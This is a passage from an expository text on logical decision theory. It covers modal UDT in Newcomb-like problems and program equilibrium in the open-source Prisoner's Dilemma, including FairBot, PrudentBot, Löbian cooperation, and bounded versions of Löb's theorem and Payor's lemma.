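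The warning appears in most of the failures so far. The table uses modal UDT in PA with action 1 first in its list, and action 1 means one-boxing in Newcomb's problem:

| Universe | Action 1 leads to | Action 2 leads to | Fully informative? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action 1 is right if PA is consistent | ambiguous | bad | no |
| W, good if PA proves action 2 | ambiguous | bad | no |
| Newcomb's problem, default two boxes | ambiguous | ambiguous | no |
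| Fallenstein's five-and-ten problem | 0 | 5 | yes |

In the last row, PA refutes neither action, since the agent takes action 1 at stage 0 and action 2 afterwards. PA also proves exactly one payoff for each action. The agent takes the action with the better provable payoff, so the test classifies its choice as optimal and flags no problem. The proposed revision of the definition, which allows extra axioms ¬□ⁿ⊥, gives the same result because the agent takes action 1 only at stage 0.

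Fallenstein concludes that modal UDT and the test share a faulty notion of what would happen. Both evaluate an action at stages where the agent takes it. If the agent doesn't actually take the action, these may all be stages where PA proves that the agent avoids it, and where the agent takes it because of that proof. If a universe gives a bad outcome whenever PA proves that the agent avoids the action, then the action appears to lead to that outcome at every stage used in the test.

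Causal decision theory avoids this by cutting the links from an action back to its causes. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* notes that logic has no good equivalent of this step. An equivalent would have to let us suppose that the agent takes action 1 without also supposing that its proof search had a different result.

### When a proof finds the agent inside a predictor

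Modal UDT reliably accounts for its own action where the universe runs the agent, but not where the universe reasons about the agent. In a formula where a occurs only outside boxes, supposing that the agent takes action 1 lets PA replace every a with ⊤, so the supposition applies to every copy of the agent that the universe runs. The supposition doesn't let PA replace □a with □⊤, because a statement can be true without being provable. To connect its action to a predictor that searches for proofs, the agent needs a proof that the prediction is correct, which is a proof of a ↔ □a.

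*agents that can predict their newcomb predictor* describes a program that has such a proof. Omega searches proofs in PA with no length limit. The agent searches proofs in ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, up to a length N. ZFC proves that PA is sound, so it proves that whatever Omega predicts is true. ZFC also has a short proof that the agent halts, and PA can prove what a halting program returns by tracing its run. ZFC therefore proves that the agent takes one box if and only if PA proves that it does. From this the agent derives that one-boxing gives 1,000,000, so it takes one box, and Omega fills that box.

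The length limit lets this agent avoid the problem that made modal UDT unpredictable. If ZFC had a proof within the limit that two-boxing gives 1,001,000, the agent would take both boxes, and ZFC could prove that it does by tracing the run. ZFC would then also prove that the second box is empty, which contradicts the first proof. So if ZFC is consistent, the search finds no such proof.

*agents that can predict their newcomb predictor* then swaps the two search methods. Omega now looks for ZFC proofs up to length N, and the agent searches for PA proofs of any length. Omega's search is finite, so PA can prove how it ends. If Omega fills the second box, PA proves that two-boxing gives 1,001,000. If Omega leaves it empty, PA proves that two-boxing gives 1,000. The agent takes both boxes in either case. ZFC can prove in advance that the agent will do this, so Omega leaves the second box empty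 and the agent gets 1,000.

*agent simulates predictor using second level oracles*, which credits the idea to Jessica Taylor, obtains both results without limits on proof length. It replaces the unlimited search in PA with PA+Π₁, and the bounded search with an unlimited search in ZFC. PA+Π₁ decides whether each of the agent's searches succeeds, and ZFC proves that PA+Π₁ is sound. An agent that uses ZFC can therefore trust a predictor that uses PA+Π₁, and takes one box. If the theories are swapped, the agent takes both boxes.

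The agent that takes both boxes has more computing power than Omega but weaker axioms. It can work out what Omega predicts but can't prove that Omega's theory is sound, so it treats the prediction as a fixed fact about the universe. A comment on *agents that can predict their newcomb predictor* suggests that two-boxing may be right for an agent that doesn't know whether the predictor's theory is consistent. The same comment still calls it worrying that PA proves "one-boxing gives 0" but not "one-boxing gives 1,000,000".

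## Modal agents and cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma

In the Prisoner's Dilemma between programs, two people each submit a program. Each program receives the other's source code and returns "cooperate" or "defect", and the game is played once. As before, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. Against any fixed move, defecting earns 1 more than cooperating, so without the exchange of source code both players should defect. With it, each program can predict the other, so its move can depend on how its opponent would treat it.

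### CliqueBot and FairBot

CliqueBot, which cooperates only with exact copies of itself, dates from the 1980s. Moshe Tennenholtz later described a pair of CliqueBots as a program equilibrium, meaning that neither player would gain by submitting a different program. CliqueBot defects against any other program, so a player who switched would get at most 1, which is less than the payoff for mutual cooperation. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) points out that two DefectBots, which always defect, are also in equilibrium.

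J. V. Howard and R. Preston McAfee invented CliqueBot independently. Their versions would have defected against each other, because Howard wrote his in BASIC and McAfee wrote his as a formula of recursion theory. LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues (2014) expect a population of such programs to split into cliques that defect against each other. Their paper, *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem*, is a workshop version of the paper by Barasz and colleagues.

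Slepnev's FairBot looks for a proof instead of a copy. Let X(Y) say that X cooperates with Y. FairBot, or FB, cooperates with Y exactly when PA proves that Y cooperates with FairBot:

```
FB(Y) ↔ □Y(FB)
```

If PA is sound, FairBot is unexploitable, since it never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it. When two FairBots meet, it seems that they could either both cooperate or both defect. Löb's theorem shows that they cooperate. Let A say that one FairBot cooperates with a differently written one, and let B say that the other cooperates in return. PA proves each of these lines:

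```
1.  A ↔ □B                      definition of one FairBot
2.  B ↔ □A                      definition of the other
3.  □(A ∧ B) → (□A ∧ □B)        necessitation and distribution
4.  □(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B)          from 1, 2 and 3
5.  A ∧ B                       from 4, by Löb's theorem
```

Since PA proves both A and B, both searches succeed and both programs cooperate. This is called Löbian cooperation. The proof uses nothing about the programs except lines 1 and 2, so the programs can be written in different languages or number their formulas differently.

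Mutual defection isn't a second solution because PA can never prove that a search fails. Both searches succeed at stage 0, so both FairBots cooperate there, and both searches therefore succeed at every later stage too. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) shows that FairBots with limits on proof length also cooperate if the limits are high enough.

The two programs can even use different theories. LaVictoire and colleagues give the example of a FairBot that searches in PA+1 and one that searches in PA with the false axiom □⊥. Their axioms contradict each other, but both theories prove everything that PA proves, so line 4 still holds. However, the false axiom can lower a FairBot's payoff against other opponents. A player that cooperates exactly when PA is inconsistent actually defects, but a FairBot with the axiom □⊥ proves that this player cooperates,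 so it cooperates and gets 0.

### FairBot as a Newcomb predictor

Playing against FairBot is the same decision problem as facing an Omega that searches for proofs. Cooperating replaces one-boxing, and the payoffs 3, 2, 1 and 0 replace 1,001,000, 1,000,000, 1,000 and 0. FairBot therefore never cooperates with modal UDT, which gets a payoff of 1 or 0.

FairBot corresponds to the Newcomb agent with a fixed target, which did better than modal UDT. A player gets a payoff of at least 2 exactly when its opponent cooperates, so FairBot cooperates exactly when PA proves that FairBot will get at least 2.

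### PrudentBot and its second test

FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, which cooperates with everyone, so it earns 2 when it could earn 3 by defecting. According to LaVictoire, Masquerade, his earlier attempt to fix this fault, didn't cooperate with the original FairBot. The group found a better player only after Barasz and Herreshoff had written their program for evaluating matches.

The result was PrudentBot, or PB, which requires two proofs before it cooperates. With DB for DefectBot, its definition is:

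```
PB(Y) ↔ □Y(PB) ∧ □(¬□⊥ → ¬Y(DB))
```

The first test, that PA proves Y cooperates with PrudentBot, makes PrudentBot unexploitable. The second test is that PA+1 proves Y defects against DefectBot. CooperateBot fails it, and FairBot passes. FairBot cooperates with DefectBot exactly when PA proves ⊥, so "FairBot defects against DefectBot" is equivalent to ¬□⊥, which PA+1 adds as an axiom and PA can't prove.

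Oesterheld (2022) explains in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* that if PA were inconsistent, every player that searches for proofs would find the proof it was looking for and cooperate, even with DefectBot.

If PrudentBot's second test used PA, PrudentBot would defect against every player whose move depends only on what is provable, including itself. Every box is true at stage 0, so such a player makes the same move there against every opponent. To pass both tests, it would have to cooperate with the weakened PrudentBot and defect against DefectBot at stage 0, which is impossible. This dependence on stage 0 is also why no modal decision theory succeeds in both V and W.

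LaVictoire and colleagues add that the second test could use a much stronger theory PA+n, which would let PrudentBot cooperate with more opponents at no risk. One such opponent is a cautious FairBot that cooperates with Y only if PA proves that PA proves that Y cooperates with it. Against DefectBot, its formula is □□⊥, which is true at stages 0 and 1. PA+1 can't prove that the cautious FairBot defects against DefectBot, so PrudentBot defects against the cautious FairBot. PA+2 can prove it, so a PrudentBot that used PA+2 in its second test would cooperate.

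### The four players against each other

Each entry gives the row player's payoff and then the column player's:

| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | FairBot | PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | 2, 2 | 0, 3 | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| DefectBot | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| FairBot | 2, 2 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| PrudentBot | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |

Against each of the four opponents, PrudentBot does at least as well as any of the others would.

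Its match with CooperateBot takes the longest to settle:

| PrudentBot against CooperateBot | Stage 0 | Stage 1 | Stage 2 and later |
|---|---|---|---|
| PA proves that CooperateBot cooperates with PrudentBot | true | true | true |
| PA+1 proves that CooperateBot defects against DefectBot | true | true | false |
| PrudentBot's move | cooperate | cooperate | defect |

CooperateBot never defects against DefectBot, but PA+1 excludes stage 0, so the first counterexample to PrudentBot's second test is at stage 1, and the test fails from stage 2 on. PrudentBot's formula in this match is □□⊥, so proving that PrudentBot defects requires PA+2.

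Against FairBot, the second test always succeeds:

| PrudentBot against FairBot | Stage 0 | Stage 1 and later |
|---|---|---|
| FairBot's move against DefectBot | cooperate | defect |
| PA+1 proves that FairBot defects against DefectBot | true | true |
| FairBot's move against PrudentBot | cooperate | cooperate |
| PrudentBot's move against FairBot | cooperate | cooperate |

Since FairBot passes the second test, PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot exactly when PA proves that FairBot cooperates with it, and FairBot cooperates exactly when PA proves that PrudentBot does. The proof for two FairBots therefore applies here too. It also applies to two PrudentBots, because PrudentBot's formula against DefectBot is also □⊥, so PrudentBot passes the second test as well.

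No player can get 3 against an unexploitable player, so the best payoff against one is 2. Any two unexploitable players that cooperate with each other are therefore in equilibrium, whether they are two FairBots, two PrudentBots or one of each. *Modal combat for games other than the prisoner's dilemma* calls FairBot against PrudentBot a strong Nash equilibrium, which for two players means that no other outcome is better for one without being worse for the other. It adds that some other games between modal agents have no such equilibrium.

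*Math for AI safety* (2026) calls the FairBot theorem a proof of concept because it shows that transparent programs can cooperate where classical game theory predicts defection. Barasz and colleagues don't conclude that intelligent, rational agents will cooperate in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. They consider the perfectly reliable exchange of source code artificial, and note that even versions with limited searches might take intractably long to compute.

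### Other ways to reach cooperation

Oesterheld compared FairBot and PrudentBot with two other designs and found that all four can cooperate with one another. Cooperation therefore doesn't require everybody to submit FairBot or PrudentBot, a requirement that would have been a milder version of CliqueBot's problem.

One of these designs, by Critch, Dennis and Russell, cooperates if PA proves "if I cooperate, my opponent cooperates". With unlimited proof searches, this player makes the same moves as FairBot, although its condition looks easier to prove. If p means that the player cooperates and q means that its opponent does, the design is p ↔ □(p → q), which has the solution □q.

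The other design, Oesterheld's own ε-grounded FairBot, simulates its opponent instead of searching for proofs. With a small probability ε, it cooperates immediately. Otherwise, it simulates the opponent playing against it and copies the opponent's move. Two such programs call each other, but each call has probability ε of ending the chain, so they don't run forever.

Let E be the statement that the ε-grounded FairBot cooperates with the ordinary FairBot. If PA proves E, the ordinary FairBot cooperates, and so the ε-grounded one does too. PA proves both steps, so it proves □E → E, and E follows by Löb's theorem. With the payoffs used here, defecting against an ε-grounded FairBot yields 1 + 2ε on average, so cooperating is at least as good if ε is at most 1/2.

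PrudentBot needs an adjustment to cooperate with an ε-grounded FairBot, which cooperates with probability ε even against DefectBot. Oesterheld's version of PrudentBot's second test requires only that the opponent defect against DefectBot with probability at least θ. The two then cooperate if θ is at most 1 − ε.

Löb's theorem isn't essential to this kind of cooperation. *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames* describes Andrew Critch's proposal to use Payor's lemma instead. The lemma says that if PA proves □(□x → x) → x, then PA proves x. Its proof is shorter than that of Löb's theorem and doesn't need the diagonal lemma:

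```
1.  x → (□x → x)            tautology
2.  □x → □(□x → x)          from 1, by necessitation and distribution
3.  □x → x                  from 2 and the assumption
4.  □(□x → x)               from 3, by necessitation
5.  x                       from 4 and the assumption
```

Let x be the statement that both players cooperate, and suppose each player cooperates exactly when PA proves □x → x. If PA proves □x → x, both cooperate, so x is true. This implication is the assumption of the lemma, so PA proves x. In GL, □(□x → x) is equivalent to □x, so using this condition instead of □x doesn't change how modal agents play. It could matter for reasoning without Löb's axiom.

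### Ranks and behaviour

PrudentBot's formula mentions DefectBot, so the definition of a modal agent has to allow references to other players. Barasz and colleagues use ranks to prevent an infinite regress of players that refer to one another. A player X is a modal agent of rank k if there are modal agents Y₁, ..., Yₙ of rank less than k and a fully modalized formula φ such that, for every opponent Z, PA proves

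```
X(Z) ↔ φ(Z(X), Z(Y₁), ..., Z(Yₙ))
```

CooperateBot, DefectBot and FairBot have rank 0 because they refer to no other players. PrudentBot has rank 1. The opponent Z can be any formula of arithmetic with one free variable, not just a modal agent. The variable stands for the code number of the player Z faces.

When two modal agents X and Y play each other, we first work out how each treats the lower-rank players that the other refers to. We then substitute Y's formula into X's. The result defines X(Y) in terms of itself, with every occurrence inside a box, so it has a unique fixed point. Barasz and colleagues prove that X(Y) is equivalent to this fixed point in PA. The moves therefore depend only on the modal formulas, not on any other feature of the source code.

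Modal agents also respond only to their opponents' behaviour. Two players are behaviourally equivalent if PA proves that they make the same move against every opponent. If Y and Z are equivalent and X is a modal agent with formula φ, PA proves Y(X) ↔ Z(X), and likewise with each lower-rank player in φ in place of X. Substituting these equivalents in φ gives X(Y) ↔ X(Z), so X makes the same move against both. CliqueBot cooperates with itself but not with a differently written program that behaves identically, so it is not a modal agent.

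PrudentBot needs its reference to another player. Barasz and colleagues prove that no modal agent of rank 0 achieves mutual cooperation with FairBot and defects against CooperateBot. To see why, let X be a rank-0 agent with formula φ, and suppose that it and FairBot cooperate with each other. FairBot cooperates only if PA proves X(FB), so PA does prove it. With CB for CooperateBot, we then have:

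```
1.  X(CB) ↔ φ(⊤)              CooperateBot always cooperates
2.  X(FB) ↔ φ(□X(FB))         definition of FairBot
3.  □X(FB) ↔ ⊤                because PA proves X(FB)
4.  X(FB) ↔ φ(⊤)              from 2 and 3
5.  X(CB)                     from 1, 4 and X(FB)
```

A rank-0 agent considers only how its opponent treats it. If the agent cooperates with FairBot, then FairBot's cooperation is provable, just like CooperateBot's, so the agent can't distinguish FairBot from CooperateBot. PrudentBot can, because it also considers how its opponent treats DefectBot, and FairBot defects against DefectBot while CooperateBot cooperates.

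### Why no player is best against everyone

No program meets the natural standard for an optimal player, which is to do as well against each opponent as any other player could. For any program X, there is an opponent that cooperates with everyone except X.

Modal agents can punish an opponent's behaviour, though they can't recognise the opponent by its text. Barasz and colleagues state that if two modal agents X and Y make different moves against some modal agent W, another modal agent cooperates with X and defects against Y. Suppose X cooperates with W and Y defects. Both moves are closed formulas, so some PA+n settles them. An agent that cooperates if and only if PA+n proves that its opponent cooperates with W will then cooperate with X and defect against Y. If X defects against W and Y cooperates, we use proofs of defection instead.

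TrollBot is an example of such a player. It cooperates with X exactly when PA proves that X cooperates with DefectBot:

```
TB(X) ↔ □X(DB)
```

CooperateBot gets 2 against TrollBot, while PrudentBot gets only 1. TrollBot cooperates only with players that cooperate with DefectBot, and they lose a point against DefectBot by doing so. The same obstacle arises in any game where programs read each other's source code. The modal format only limits the grounds on which an opponent can treat players differently.

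JustBot presents a different difficulty. It cooperates with X exactly when PA proves that X cooperates with FairBot:

```
JB(X) ↔ □X(FB)
```

The right-hand side is also FairBot's definition, so JustBot and FairBot are behaviourally equivalent. But JustBot's move depends on how X treats FairBot, so X's move against JustBot has no direct effect on it. A program that cooperates only with FairBot's exact source code would defect against JustBot and get 3. Modal agents can't do this because they have to treat JustBot and FairBot alike.

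This obstacle comes from the modal format, which frees agents from having to recognise rewritten copies but also prevents them from distinguishing equivalent programs. Against JustBot, a player would need to make that distinction, which it can do by reading the source code, at least in simple cases.

WaitFairBot exploits the finite depth of a modal agent's reasoning. For a number K, its formula is

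```
WFB(X) ↔ ¬□ᴷ⁺¹⊥ ∧ □(¬□ᴷ⊥ → X(WFB))
```

WaitFairBot defects at stages 0 to K, and after that it cooperates if PA+K proves that its opponent cooperates. Barasz and colleagues state that every modal agent that defects against DefectBot fails to reach mutual cooperation with WaitFairBot once K is large enough. They omit the proof because of its length, but reasoning by stages gives a short one.

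Let X be a modal agent that defects against DefectBot. Its move at stage K depends only on its opponent's moves at earlier stages. WaitFairBot defects against everyone at those stages, so X makes the same move at stage K as it would against DefectBot. X's formula against DefectBot is closed and has a constant truth value from some stage d onward. If K is at least d, X defects at stage K. PA+K then can't prove that X cooperates, so WaitFairBot also defects at every later stage, and X defects in response.

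A FairBot that searches in a stronger theory can wait long enough. With K = 1, the moves are:

| | Stage 0 | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 and later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot in PA | cooperate | defect | defect | defect |
| WaitFairBot in response | defect | defect | defect | defect |
| FairBot in PA+2 | cooperate | cooperate | cooperate | cooperate |
| WaitFairBot in response | defect | defect | cooperate | cooperate |

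In general, a FairBot in PA+(K + 1) cooperates with the WaitFairBot for K, but not with a WaitFairBot for a larger number. As in the optimality theorem for modal UDT, no single agent suits every problem, although each problem has an agent that suits it.

The failure against this family of opponents is due to the modal format. A FairBot that searched in PA with all the axioms ¬□ⁿ⊥ added would cooperate with every WaitFairBot and still defect against DefectBot, but no modal formula defines it. But we could build another opponent that cooperates only if that larger theory is consistent and proves that the FairBot cooperates. By Gödel's second theorem, the larger theory can't prove that this opponent cooperates, so the FairBot defects. The same construction works against any FairBot that relies on one fixed, consistent theory of this kind.

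LaVictoire suggested that allowing quantifiers over agents would remove these obstacles, though it might introduce new ones. TrollBot would still be a problem, because its discrimination doesn't depend on the language its opponents use. Barasz and colleagues left open whether a weaker standard of optimality could work. A later comment on *modal combat* concludes that the evidence is now against any deeply useful standard.

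### Is PrudentBot good enough?

Barasz and colleagues argue that PrudentBot is good enough for the modal agents one might expect to meet. Some opponents, like CooperateBot and DefectBot, act without using predictions, while others, like FairBot and PrudentBot, use them in a meaningful way. TrollBot and JustBot, they say, are unlikely to arise naturally.

They also defend PrudentBot's defection against CooperateBot, which might seem ungrateful. In their example, somebody with a cold would rather stay at home than infect others. The virus could mutate and put its host in hospital, where it might have a small chance of causing a full outbreak, but it is very unlikely to mutate this way. Formally, this can be a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the virus cooperates, yet nobody would feel obliged to cooperate in return by going out and infecting their friends. LaVictoire adds that the argument doesn't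 apply to things whose welfare we care about, because if we prefer mutual cooperation to exploiting them, the game is no longer a Prisoner's Dilemma.

Defecting against CooperateBot can also protect a population of cooperators. Suppose players meet in random pairs and the more successful types spread. CooperateBots among FairBots get 2 in every match, just as FairBots do, so their numbers can drift upward. Once they make up more than half the population, a DefectBot averages more than 2 and starts to spread. PrudentBots prevent this by exploiting CooperateBots. However, PrudentBots cooperate with FairBots, so FairBots can gradually replace them, and CooperateBots can then return.

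The claim that troublesome opponents are unlikely is harder to defend. The LessWrong contest announcement *Prisoner's Dilemma (with visible source code) Tournament* gives an example of a valid entry that cooperates exactly when its opponent would cooperate with a program that always cooperates. This entry defects against PrudentBot, which gets 1, and cooperates with FairBot, which gets 2. Its author wrote it to illustrate the rules, not to defeat PrudentBot.

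The same program appears in a comment under LaVictoire's announcement of the paper, as the first level of a series called PsTitTatBot. Level 0 is CooperateBot. Each higher level simulates its opponent's match against the level below and copies the opponent's move. PrudentBot defects against level 0, so level 1 defects against PrudentBot. PrudentBot therefore defects against level 1, and so on up the series:

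| Opponent | PrudentBot's payoff | FairBot's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Level 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Every higher level | 1 | 2 |

PrudentBot gains 1 point at level 0 and loses 1 at every other level. No player can avoid this kind of trade-off. Defecting against any level earns an extra point there but makes the next level defect, because each level responds to how the player treats the level below.

Whether PrudentBot is good enough depends on which opponents people submit. The LessWrong contest had 21 entries, and the three most successful ignored their opponents' source code and moved at random. PrudentBot would defect against all three, which is the best response to a player that doesn't react to its opponent.

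## Which cooperation results hold for programs with limited resources

FairBot, as Barasz and colleagues define it, searches for a proof that its opponent cooperates. Against an opponent that defects, this search never ends, so FairBot never returns a move. A version that always halts searches only the proofs of at most k characters. It cooperates if one of them shows that its opponent cooperates, and otherwise defects.

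### What a limit on proof length changes

When a program can only search for proofs up to a certain length, a failed search doesn't show that no proof exists. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, illustrate this with a program called CUPOD, for "cooperate unless proof of defection". It defects only if it finds a proof of at most k characters that its opponent defects. With a limit of 10 characters, CUPOD cooperates against DefectBot because the proof that DefectBot defects is too long. With a limit of a billion characters, it finds the proof and defects.

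A limited search is also a finite calculation, so if it fails, PA can prove that it fails. If PA is consistent, it can never prove that an unlimited search fails. But the obvious proof that a limited search fails goes through every string the search covers. Even with an alphabet of two symbols, there are more than 10³⁰ strings of length 100. Such a proof is much longer than the limit, so another player with a similar limit won't find it.

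PA proves every move of a player with a limited search. What matters is whether the proof is short enough for the other player to find. GL can't answer this question, because its box ignores length. If □[n]A means that PA has a proof of A with at most n characters, two familiar principles of GL change as follows:

```
without limits:   □(A → B) → (□A → □B)
with limits:      □[m](A → B) → (□[n]A → □[m + n + c]B)

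without limits:   □A → □□A
with limits:      □[n]A → □[e·n]□[n]A
```

In the first pair, c leaves room to write down the conclusion B. In the second pair, PA proves that a proof exists by writing it out and checking it. Critch and colleagues assume that this takes at most a constant e times the length of the original proof. Every proof about a proof search therefore uses up part of the limit.

A limit on proof length also makes players sensitive to how their opponents are written. Suppose we add a long, useless calculation to CooperateBot. It still cooperates with everyone, so every modal agent treats it like the original. But if the shortest proof that it cooperates is longer than k, a FairBot with limit k defects against it. Critch and colleagues regard this as an advantage because it rewards only programs whose cooperation is easy to verify.

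### A claim from 2014 and its revision

In 2014, Barasz and colleagues worked with formulas of arithmetic rather than programs, because proofs about programs that call each other are difficult and depend on delicate bounds on proof length. They called this a "bait-and-switch" and justified it by saying that all their tools had equally useful bounded versions. They wrote that readers could construct programs corresponding to every agent in the paper, and that with the right parameters all its theorems would hold for those programs.

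The note on the April 2021 revision says that these bounded analogues had not yet been proved. The theorems about unlimited searches don't depend on them, but the general inference from those theorems to programs that someone could run lost its support.

The original paper discussed only one case in any detail, a FairBot that checks all proofs up to a length N. It said that two such players would cooperate, by a bounded version of Löb's theorem, if N was large enough. Critch published a proof of this case before the revision appeared.

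### Critch's bounded version of Löb's theorem

Löb's theorem doesn't apply to a FairBot that can only search for proofs up to some length k. Let A be the statement that such a FairBot cooperates with a copy of itself. The theorem requires PA to prove □A → A, but PA can directly prove only □[k]A → A, where □[k]A means that A has a proof within the limit. A longer proof of A wouldn't make the FairBot cooperate, because it would never find that proof. Critch pointed this out in *The Problem of IndignationBot, Part 3*, using a limit of 10¹⁰⁰ characters as his example. He also complained that the agents in the 2014 paper were functions that no program can compute, rather than algorithms. In *The Problem of IndignationBot, Part 4*, he announced a theorem showing that limited FairBots cooperate too.

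The theorem is about a family of statements p(k), one for each number k. For example, p(k) could say that two FairBots with limit k cooperate. Let lg k be the base-2 logarithm of k, which is roughly the number of binary digits needed to write k. In the version that Critch and colleagues use, the theorem says:

**Let f be an increasing computable function that grows faster than lg k. If PA proves □[f(k)]p(k) → p(k) for all k above some number k₁, then there is a number k₂ such that PA proves p(k) for all k above k₂.**

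Critch calls this the parametric bounded Löb theorem, because k is a parameter in all its statements. The agents may use any other proof system that meets certain efficiency conditions.

"Faster than lg k" must mean that for every constant c, f(k) exceeds c·lg k once k is large enough. Critch and colleagues require this only for "some positive constant", which is too weak. The function (lg k)/1000 would then qualify, although a proof that short cannot even contain the number k. PA could prove that p(k) has no proof within this limit, so the theorem's assumption would hold for every p(k), true or false.

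The proof follows that of Löb's theorem but keeps track of lengths. It uses a second function g, which grows faster than lg k but slowly enough that any fixed multiple of g(k) eventually fits into f(k). If f(k) is k, for example, g(k) can be the square root of k, rounded down. In outline, PA proves these lines for all large k:

```
1.  ψ(k) ↔ (□[g(k)]ψ(k) → p(k))      diagonal lemma
2.  □[g(k)]ψ(k) → □[f(k)]p(k)        from 1
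3.  □[g(k)]ψ(k) → p(k)               from 2 and the assumption
4.  ψ(k)                             from 1 and 3
5.  □[g(k)]ψ(k)                      from 4
6.  p(k)                             from 3 and 5
```

The lengths matter in lines 2 and 5. For line 2, suppose ψ(k) has a proof of at most g(k) characters. Checking this proof in PA takes at most e·g(k) characters, and combining the result with line 1 proves p(k). The total length is a fixed multiple of g(k) plus a fixed multiple of lg k, so it is at most f(k) when k is large.

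Line 5 uses the fact that lines 1 to 4 form a single proof for all large k. Substituting a particular number for k turns this into a proof of ψ(k) for that number. The new proof's length is a constant plus a multiple of lg k, so it fits within g(k) when k is large enough. If g grew no faster than lg k, the proof might never fit.

For two copies of a limited FairBot, f(k) is k. If PA has a proof of at most k characters that the player cooperates with its copy, the player finds the proof and cooperates. The theorem's assumption therefore holds, and the two copies cooperate for every k above some threshold.

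### A gap in the proof, and an unknown threshold

In 2026, the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol found a gap in the published proof while checking an open problem for *Math for AI safety*. It proposed a repair, and Critch corrected the theorem's hypothesis in July. The open problem is now to establish the "internal domination" that the theorem requires, for a specific proof system and encoding of formulas. Internal domination probably means that the proof system itself can prove that f grows fast enough. In the outline above, the lengths in lines 2 and 5 have to fit, and PA has to be able to verify that they do.

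In *Proving Your Way to Cooperation*, Duclaux and colleagues (2026) formalized nine programs in the proof assistant Lean, with machine-checked proofs of how they play against each other. They also built an automated system that writes such proofs for pairs of programs. According to *Math for AI safety*, their work includes a version of Critch's theorem, proved in a proof calculus made for the purpose.

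Neither the theorem nor its repair specifies how large k must be. *Math for AI safety* asks a general question about Löb's theorem: given the length of a proof of □P → P, how long can the shortest proof of P be? A polynomial bound with explicit constants would let a programmer calculate how large a limit to choose. Without one, we know that two limited FairBots cooperate when the limit is above some threshold, but not whether a billion characters is enough.

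The length of the proof also doesn't determine how long it takes to find. Critch and colleagues define a search that tries all strings in alphabetical order, which takes time exponential in the proof's length. The theorem holds for any search order, though, and if both programs start with the proof that they cooperate, they find it in a fraction of a second. Critch and colleagues conjecture that two limited FairBots with a better search method could run and cooperate on an ordinary computer, and they list building such a pair as an open problem.

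### Which matches have proofs

Critch and colleagues call the limited FairBot DUPOC, for "defect unless proof of cooperation". Their other players include CUPOD and two that look for proofs of implications:

- CIMCIC cooperates if it proves "if I cooperate, my opponent cooperates".
- DIMCID defects if it proves "if I cooperate, my opponent defects".

For each match, we can compare what they proved about limited players with the result for unlimited ones, which follows from GL:

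| Match | Limited searches, large k | Unlimited searches |
|---|---|---|
| FairBot against FairBot | both cooperate | both cooperate |
| CIMCIC against CIMCIC | both cooperate | both cooperate |
| FairBot against CIMCIC | both cooperate | both cooperate |
| CUPOD against CUPOD | both defect | both defect |
| DIMCID against DIMCID | both defect | both defect |
| CUPOD against DIMCID | both defect | both defect |
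| FairBot against CUPOD | open | FairBot defects, CUPOD cooperates |
| CIMCIC against CUPOD | open | CIMCIC defects, CUPOD cooperates |

The results of matches between identical players surprise most people. Two CUPODs defect against each other, although CUPOD seems more cooperative than FairBot because it cooperates by default and never defects against a player that cooperates with it. Each CUPOD defects if it proves that the other does, so a proof that both defect would cause both to defect, and Critch's theorem shows that a short enough proof exists. Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what two limited FairBots would do. After five minutes of discussion, about 95% wrongly expected both players to run out of search time without finding a proof and defect.

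The proof that two CIMCICs cooperate shows why the theorem allows functions other than f(k) = k. Suppose PA has a proof of at most k/2 characters that both players cooperate. Adding a fixed number c of characters turns this into a proof of the implication each player searches for. If k is at least 2c, the longer proof fits within the limit of k characters, so both players find it and cooperate. The theorem therefore applies with f(k) equal to k/2, rounded down.

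The open matches are harder because both searches may have to fail. In the unlimited match between FairBot and CUPOD, the stages are:

| | Stage 0 | Stage 1 and later |
|---|---|---|
| PA proves that CUPOD cooperates | true | false |
| PA proves that FairBot defects | true | false |
| FairBot's move | cooperate | defect |
| CUPOD's move | defect | cooperate |

Critch and colleagues conjecture that the limited players make the same moves as the unlimited ones from stage 1 on. If so, FairBot defects, and PA can prove this by tracing FairBot's run. CUPOD must not find that proof, or it would defect too. We would therefore need to show that every proof of FairBot's defection is longer than CUPOD's limit. Critch's theorem only shows that short proofs exist, so it can't help.

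These results don't cover PrudentBot either, and Critch and colleagues include a bounded PrudentBot and a bounded version of GL among their ten open problems. To handle PrudentBot's second test, the argument for FairBot needs two additions: a short proof in PA+1 that the opponent defects against DefectBot, and a short proof in PA that PrudentBot finds that proof. Critch and colleagues say it is unclear whether existing results in logic are enough to produce bounded versions of all the modal agents. Their theorems show that Löbian cooperation is still possible when proof length is limited, but they don't restore the general claim from 2014.

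FairBot keeps some of its robustness when its resources are limited. It is unexploitable at any limit, provided its proof system is sound. At large limits, it cooperates with its own copies and, roughly speaking, with any other player that always cooperates when its opponent's cooperation is easy to verify.

The result also extends to players that act with some randomness. Consider a player that looks for a proof that its opponent cooperates with probability at least q, and cooperates with probability q if it finds one. For large k and q of at least 1/2, the probability that two such players both cooperate is at least 2q − 1. If q is 0.9, this probability is at least 0.8, or 0.81 if their random choices are independent.

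### Payor's lemma with limits

Critch and colleagues asked in 2022 whether Löb's theorem has a more direct proof that doesn't use the diagonal lemma. Payor's lemma derives x from □(□x → x) → x, and its proof already avoids the diagonal lemma.

In an online discussion of the lemma, one participant sketched a bounded version with a shorter and a longer limit, but hadn't written out the calculations. We can add limits a and b to the lemma's proof as follows:

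```
1.  □[b](□[a]x → x) → x          assumption
2.  □[a]x → □[b](□[a]x → x)      because x implies □[a]x → x
3.  □[a]x → x                    from 1 and 2
4.  □[b](□[a]x → x)              from 3, if its proof fits into b
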